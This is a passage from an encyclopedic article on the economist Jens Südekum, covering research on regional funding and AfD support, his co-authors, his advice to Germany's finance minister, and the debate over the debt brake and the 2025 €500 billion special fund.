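Heddesheimer and colleagues tested part of this answer by asking whether regional funding reduced support for the AfD, Germany's far-right party. Since 2020 the federal government has grouped more than 20 programmes for weak regions in one system, the GFS. The four researchers compared how much GFS money each county received in 2022 with the results of state elections in Lower Saxony in October 2022 and in Bavaria and Hesse a year later.

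Funding goes to poor regions, where the AfD is strong anyway, so a simple comparison would suggest that it helps the party. They therefore looked at how the vote changed from the previous election:

AfD_ist = Σ_τ β_τ · 1(t=τ) · GFS_i + Σ_τ γ_τ · 1(t=τ) · X_i + α_i + δ_st + ε_ist

AfD_ist is the party's vote share in area i of state s at election t, and GFS_i is funding per head. The term 1(t=τ) equals one at election τ and zero otherwise. X_i stands for local characteristics such as GDP per head and the share of industrial jobs. The term α_i removes permanent differences between areas, and δ_st removes anything that affected a whole state at one election. β then measures the extra change in the AfD vote where funding was higher.

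An increase of one standard deviation in infrastructure funding lowered the AfD's share by 0.23 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.41. Business support had an estimated effect of −0.13 points, which is not statistically significant, and programmes for civil society had no clear effect. Infrastructure funding lowered the AfD's share by 0.41 points in counties with many jobs in emissions-intensive occupations, while its effect in other counties was indistinguishable from zero.

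Heddesheimer and colleagues put the reduction at 0.60 points per €100 a head overall and 1.00 point in the counties with many such jobs. The average county received only about €30 a head for infrastructure, so €100 would be a very large increase. These figures are also rough, since the 0.23-point estimate and the reported standard deviation of about €52 imply 0.44 points per €100, not 0.60.

*Targeted Infrastructure Spending Slows AfD Gains In Germany's Industrial Heartlands* (Social Europe, 2026) illustrates the result by comparing two counties with similar structures, though a single pair chosen as an example is weak evidence. Cham in Bavaria received €281 a head, almost all of it for infrastructure, and the AfD gained 4.9 points there between 2018 and 2023. In Dillingen an der Donau, the party gained 7.8 points over the same period.

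There are other reasons for caution. Some of the programmes existed before 2020, so regional funding was already being paid at the time of the earlier elections. Lower Saxony voted before the end of 2022, when much of what that year's money paid for can hardly have been visible. Some results for single programmes are also hard to believe, given that the civil society programmes together paid no county more than about €5 a head. Multigenerational community centres appear to raise the AfD vote by 0.27 points, and advice to municipalities on population change appears to lower it by 0.22, with both effects statistically significant.

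Südekum and his co-authors called the effects modest and noted that the AfD gained support across Germany regardless of funding. They also wrote that regional policy should not be judged mainly by elections. Their more practical finding may be that grants for research and university start-ups go less often to regions under pressure from climate policy. These regions therefore get roads and industrial parks but little help in developing new industries.

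### Co-authors

The table shows the number of journal articles listed by RePEc that Südekum wrote with his most frequent co-authors. It includes articles in policy journals but not working papers.

| Co-author | Articles | Years | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfgang Dauth | 7 | 2014–2022 | Trade, robots, matching in cities |
| Sebastian Findeisen | 7 | 2008–2022 | Trade, robots, matching, industrial change in cities |
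| Uwe Blien | 6 | 2005–2014 | Local job growth, wages, cultural diversity |
| Michael Pflüger | 5 | 2005–2013 | Theory of agglomeration, regional policy, subsidies for new firms |
| Kristian Giesen | 4 | 2010–2014 | Distribution of city sizes |
| Kristian Behrens, Giordano Mion and Yasusada Murata | 3 each | 2014–2020 | Trade, productivity, market inefficiency |
| Christian Schwarz | 3 | 2012–2016 | Global supply chains, research investment |
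| Alfred Lameli | 3 | 2012–2015 | Dialects, trade and migration |
| Katja Wolf | 3 | 2006–2014 | Local job growth and cultural diversity, all with Blien |
| Michael Hüther | 3 | 2019–2020 | Debt brake (Germany's limit on government borrowing), pandemic policy |

Pflüger was his main collaborator on theory. Building on the dissertation, they studied when agglomeration is gradual and easily reversed, and whether regional policy can be justified on efficiency grounds. With Giesen he studied Zipf's law, the pattern in which a country's largest city has about twice the population of the second largest and three times that of the third. Findeisen and Südekum published their first joint article, on how industries come and go in German cities, in 2008, six years before their trade study with Dauth. *Training or Retiring?*, a recent working paper by Südekum, Dauth, Alexander Bertermann and Ludger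 Woessmann, is about how labour markets adjust to trade and new technology.

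## Government advice and positions on economic policy

Germany's constitution limits how much its governments can borrow, including for the regional programmes Südekum recommends. Much of his policy work since 2019 has been about this limit. He argued against it as an academic, helped design a way around it in 2025, and now advises the minister responsible for spending the money borrowed as a result.

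### Advisory posts

In 2018 Südekum joined the foreign trade council of North Rhine-Westphalia. In 2020 Peter Altmaier, then federal economics minister, appointed him to the ministry's Scientific Advisory Board. The board advises through letters and expert opinions and, according to DICE, chooses its own subjects.

In 2025 Lars Klingbeil, the finance minister and chairman of the Social Democrats (SPD), appointed Südekum his personal representative for macroeconomic development. Südekum advises the finance ministry on the economy as a whole and on fiscal policy. The post is honorary, and he remains independent and outside the ministry, according to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Jens Südekum becomes personal advisor to Finance Minister Klingbeil*. He still teaches, but fewer courses. His seat on the economics ministry's board is suspended while he advises Klingbeil.

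He has also advised the European Commission, the OECD and the World Trade Organisation. He co-wrote a 2021 paper with Gabriel Felbermayr and three other economists on a carbon border adjustment, a charge on imports based on the emissions from making them. They presented the adjustment as a building block for a "climate club" of countries that cooperate on climate policy.

### The debt brake

Germany wrote the debt brake into its constitution in 2009. It limits the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35 per cent of GDP a year, or about €15 billion at today's GDP. The structural deficit excludes the effects of the business cycle, so the government may borrow more in a recession and less in a boom. Parliament can suspend the limit in an emergency, as it did during the pandemic. Until 2025 the sixteen federal states could not run structural deficits at all.

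In *Die Schuldenbremse* (2019), Hüther and Südekum called Germany's debt brake "a wrong fiscal rule in the wrong place". Michael Hüther heads the employer-funded German Economic Institute (IW), which had been one of the brake's strongest supporters. The two economists started from the bond market, where the yield on Germany's thirty-year bond fell to zero on 2 August 2019. A month earlier, the government had been able to borrow for ten years at −0.4 per cent. According to *Die Schuldenbremse*, with inflation at 2 per cent, the government would repay just under 56 cents in real terms for each euro it borrowed for thirty years at zero interest. Investors were in effect paying Germany to borrow from them, but the debt brake prevented it from borrowing much.

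There is also a problem with the limit itself. If the government runs a deficit of d per cent of GDP every year and GDP grows at a rate g before adjusting for inflation, the debt ratio b develops as

b_t = b_(t−1) / (1+g) + d

and eventually settles at d(1+g)/g. With d at 0.35 per cent and g at 3 per cent, the debt ends up at about 12 per cent of GDP, whatever its level at the start. Few economists have argued that 12 per cent is the right level for Germany. The introduction to a journal debate, *Schuldenbremse* (2019), summarised the critics' view that the limit pushes debt too low, and that low debt makes little sense if interest rates stay below nominal growth for good.

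Hüther said he changed his mind because the task had shifted from repairing the budget to preparing for the future. An obvious objection is that circumstances always change, so a rule that politicians may drop whenever that happens would hardly constrain them.

Supporters of the debt brake make a political argument more than a financial one. Niklas Potrafke of the ifo Institute, debating Hüther in *Ist die Schuldenbremse zeitgemäß?* (2024), said that the rule makes politicians set priorities and examine their spending carefully. The Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2025), a pro-market foundation, expects debt to creep upwards without an effective rule. Lars Feld, in a paper for the Wirtschaftsrat (2026), a business association close to the Christian Democrats, argued that the stability of the eurozone depends on sound public finances and on whether people expect them to stay sound.

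The fall in German debt from 81.8 per cent of GDP in 2009 to 60.9 per cent in 2018 is weaker evidence for the debt brake than it seems. A long economic upswing and low interest rates probably caused most of the fall, as the introduction to the 2019 debate pointed out.

The argument that the state could borrow for free also weakened when interest rates rose sharply from 2022. By then Südekum was relying more on the need for investment. In *Ökonomik der Zeitenwende*, a presentation at the Chancellery in June 2023, Südekum (2023) described the government's costly relief programmes for the energy crisis as small compared with the investment needed to transform the economy over the coming decades. He expected most of that investment to be private, but thought the state might have to encourage it. This case for borrowing can still hold at higher interest rates if the investment earns enough to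 justify them.

The German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government by law, takes a position between the two camps. In *Adapting the debt brake pragmatically*, it unanimously called the brake more rigid than necessary but wanted to keep it. It proposed a transition period after emergencies, higher deficit limits when debt is low, and a method of adjusting for the business cycle that needs fewer revisions.

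### From the four economists' proposal to the special fund

While the Christian Democrats and the SPD were negotiating a coalition after the February 2025 federal election, Südekum wrote a proposal with Hüther, ifo president Clemens Fuest and Moritz Schularick, the head of the Kiel Institute for the World Economy. According to press reports at the time, the four wanted two special funds outside the debt brake, one of about €400 billion for defence and one of €400 to €500 billion for infrastructure.

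The parties agreed on something similar on 4 March. The old Bundestag voted on the constitutional changes before the newly elected one met, because they needed a two-thirds majority and the AfD and the Left Party would have had enough seats in the new Bundestag to block them.

| | Four economists, as reported | Enacted in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Special fund of about €400 billion | No ceiling: the brake no longer applies to spending above 1 per cent of GDP |
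| Infrastructure | Special fund of €400–500 billion | Special fund of €500 billion over twelve years, also for climate neutrality |

The defence exemption also covers civil protection, the intelligence services, IT security and aid to countries under illegal attack. The sixteen states together may now run a structural deficit of 0.35 per cent of GDP. Of the €500 billion, €100 billion goes to the states and municipalities and €100 billion to the federal climate fund, which leaves €300 billion for other federal investment. According to Dullien (2026), in *Reform der Schuldenbremse*, the parts of the old rule that remain are the adjustment for the business cycle and the provision for emergency loans.

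The largest difference is in defence, where a €400 billion fund runs out, whereas the exemption has no end date or upper limit. There is a good argument that the package gives the looser borrowing terms to the wrong kind of spending. Soldiers' pay and ammunition are mostly running costs, which a state should eventually cover from taxes, while roads and railways last for decades but have credit for only twelve years. The IMK (2025), a research institute of the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, also saw the risk to public finances in the defence exemption rather than in borrowing for additional investment. Under the plans of summer 2025, net borrowing in the regular federal budget would rise to €126 billion by 2029, according to the Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2025).

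Südekum told *Der Spiegel* about a year later that a master plan of reforms would ideally have come first. "We had to take the second step before the first", he said in the interview, which osna.fm summarised in *Economic Advisor Calls Attention to Investment Backlog, Even With New SVIK Fund*.

### Did the fund pay for new investment?

The constitution allows the fund to be used only for "additional" investment. Without this rule, the government could pay for an already planned railway line from the fund instead of the regular budget and spend the money it saved on something else. The railway would still be built, but the new debt would in effect have financed that other spending.

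Parliament's safeguard against this is weak. The law treats investment from the fund as additional if at least 10 per cent of the regular federal budget is for investment, but the share was previously about 11 per cent, according to the IW's information service iwd (2025). In a budget of €500 billion, the government can therefore move €5 billion of existing investment into the fund and still comply. *Versprochen, gebrochen* (2025), a commentary in the journal *Wirtschaftsdienst*, explained that the test applies to the budget as planned. Investment money that is never spent therefore counts too. There is no such test for the states or the climate fund. Christian Ochsner, who works for the Council of Economic Experts, called this "a massive problem" in comments published by Clean Energy Wire.

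The government has struggled to reach even 10 per cent. According to INSM, an employer-funded campaign group, the ifo Institute found that the government met the quota only by moving €4.2 billion for roads and railways from the fund to the defence budget as "defence-relevant" transport investment.

Estimates of how much of the borrowing pays for additional investment differ widely. Clean Energy Wire's *Economists, business leaders warn of misuse one year after Germany adopted €500bn* reports ifo's headline figure for 2025. *Monitoring der Investitionen des Bundes*, by the ifo researchers Höslinger and Lay (2026), gives a more cautious figure for the same year. Hüther's institute, the IW (2025), examined the plans up to 2029. The finance ministry's chief economist, Armin Steinbach, replied to ifo in the FAZ, and Brussels Signal's *German Government denies it misspent 95 per cent of record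 investment package* (2026) summarised his reply.

| Estimate | Period | Share of the borrowing that is additional investment |
|---|---|---|
| ifo | 2025 | About 5 per cent |
| Höslinger and Lay | 2025 | At most 25 per cent |
| IW | Plans to 2029 | Slightly more than half |
| Steinbach | Current legislative period | 95 per cent |

Most of the gap between ifo and Steinbach comes from what each compares the spending with. ifo found that federal investment was only €1.3 billion higher in 2025 than in 2024 (Brussels Signal, 2026). If that increase was 5 per cent of what the government borrowed through the fund that year, it borrowed roughly €25 billion. Steinbach instead compared the spending with what would have happened without the fund, and said the government would have had to cut investment.

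He has a point, since this year's budget would not necessarily have matched last year's. But his baseline is a guess about cuts that never happened. Getting 95 per cent for 2025 alone requires assuming that investment would otherwise have fallen by more than €20 billion that year. His defence is also politically awkward, because the parties had promised voters more investment, not protection from cuts.

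Almost €30 billion of the federal investment planned for 2025 went unspent. In response, Südekum told *Der Spiegel* that this must not happen every year, and he hoped that a new law to speed up approval for infrastructure projects would help. Slow planning offices may well explain why investment rose so little, but not why the government moved existing projects into the fund. That is the main complaint of Fuest, Südekum's co-author on the 2025 proposal, who said that politicians had used the money almost entirely to plug holes in the budget.

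Oliver Krischer, the Green transport minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, complained that the fund was indirectly paying for a VAT cut for restaurants, and that the states' €100 billion was distributed by tax revenue and population instead of need. He estimated that renovating all transport routes in his state would cost about €130 billion, more than all sixteen states together receive from the fund.

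The package's economic effect also depends on how the money is used. In 2025 the Berlin institute DIW calculated that a €500 billion investment package would raise output by about 1 per cent in 2026 and by more than 2 per cent on average from 2027 (Dany-Knedlik, Kriwoluzky and Rieth, *Sondervermögen für Infrastruktur*). That spring the German Council of Economic Experts (2025) also saw great opportunities in the package, but warned against using it for consumption. By November the Council had seen the government's actual plans, and in its annual report (2025) it expected the fund and the defence spending to have only a minor effect on growth. It also expected debt to rise above 85 per cent of GDP by 2035, and asked for stricter rules on additionality.

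In September 2026 Germany's leading economic research institutes doubled their growth forecast but still told the government to save money and pursue reforms more reliably, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Herbstgutachten* (2026). They subtitled their joint report "Finanzpolitik auf Abwegen", or "fiscal policy gone astray". The higher forecast leaves the argument about the fund open, because borrowed money raises demand in the short run whether or not the government invests it.

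### The 2026 reform agenda and potential growth

Südekum's longer-term answer to worries about debt is faster growth. He helped draft a reform agenda that Klingbeil presented in 2026. He told the broadcaster ntv that "a doubling of potential growth is absolutely realistic" within the current legislative period, from roughly 0.5 to 1.0 per cent a year. He considered this forecast fairly conservative, according to osna.fm's *German Economic Reforms Aim to Double Growth Potential, Economist Says*.

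Potential growth is how fast an economy can expand when it uses its workers and machines at normal capacity, so a temporary boom does not count. Economists usually estimate it from three components. With the weights that the European Commission uses,

potential growth = productivity growth + 0.35 × growth of capital + 0.65 × growth of hours worked

Germany's figure is low mainly because its workforce is shrinking. The agenda is meant to bring more people into work, lengthen working hours, and raise productivity through new technology and investment.

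By the formula, if hours worked had to provide the whole additional half-point, they would need to grow about 0.8 percentage points a year faster than they otherwise would. Over four years that is about 3 per cent more hours, equivalent to some 1.4 million additional workers in a country with about 46 million. Growth in productivity and capital would reduce the hours needed, but investment takes years to build up and nobody knows how to reliably plan productivity growth. A doubling is possible, but calling it conservative seems too confident, especially for a single legislative period.

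Südekum supported his forecast by comparing the agenda with the previous government's less ambitious plans. Experts had estimated the effect of those plans on the economy's potential at up to 0.9 per cent. The comparison supports his forecast only if that figure referred to yearly growth. If it referred to a one-off rise in the level of output, it equals less than two years of the extra growth he expects. The DIW and Council estimates do not settle the matter either, because they cover the borrowed money and not the reforms. Südekum helped write the programme, so his forecast is best read as a participant's view.

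He also said that the additional growth would keep the special funds and the public debt sustainable. At a debt ratio of 85 per cent, an extra half a percentage point of growth lowers the ratio by about 0.4 points a year because GDP is larger. Higher tax revenue would lower it further if the government did not spend it. Faster growth would therefore help a good deal, but over a few years it could not offset deficits of several per cent of GDP.

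### The commission on reforming the debt brake

The coalition also promised a permanent reform of the debt brake and set up an expert commission to propose one. Südekum is not a member. osna.fm's *Expert Panel Gears Up* lists its fifteen members, including three politicians as joint chairs: Stephan Weil of the SPD, and Eckhardt Rehberg and Stefan Müller from the Christian Democratic side. The list also includes Fuest, Sebastian Dullien of the IMK, and Monika Schnitzer, who chairs the Council of Economic Experts.

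The commission works independently, but the finance ministry supports it and it may consult outside experts. Südekum could therefore have some informal influence on its proposals through his advice to Klingbeil, though he has no formal role in them.

The expert commission began work on 11 September 2025, according to Dezernat Zukunft (2025), the think tank of another member, Philippa Sigl-Glöckner. Its task was to find a rule that would allow steady investment after the special fund runs out and still limit debt. By July 2026 it had failed to agree on one. *Expertenkommission legt zwei Reformmodelle für Schuldenbremse vor* (2026), which cites the FAZ, reported two competing models, while n-tv (2026), in a report based on the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, reported three. The coalition parties were also divided, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Schwarz-Rot* (2026). Even if they agreed, they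 would need opposition votes to change the constitution.

### Independence and influence

Südekum was already prominent before he took his present post. He came eighth in a Media Tenor ranking, with Fuest first and Veronika Grimm, a member of the Council of Economic Experts, second. The campaign group INSM commissioned the ranking, according to DICE, and later publicised ifo's criticism of the fund.

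Südekum is formally independent because he draws no salary from the ministry and keeps his professorship. He has used that independence to complain publicly about unspent money. The harder problem is that he now judges policies he helped design, for a minister who also leads a political party. This does not make him wrong, but it is relevant when reading his interviews. Fuest also helped design the fund and became one of its sharpest critics, but he does not work for the minister who spends it.

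In November 2026, Südekum sharply criticised attempts by AfD co-leader Tino Chrupalla to win over German business, according to *Ökonom wirft AfD-Führung wirtschaftspolitisches Theaterspiel vor*.
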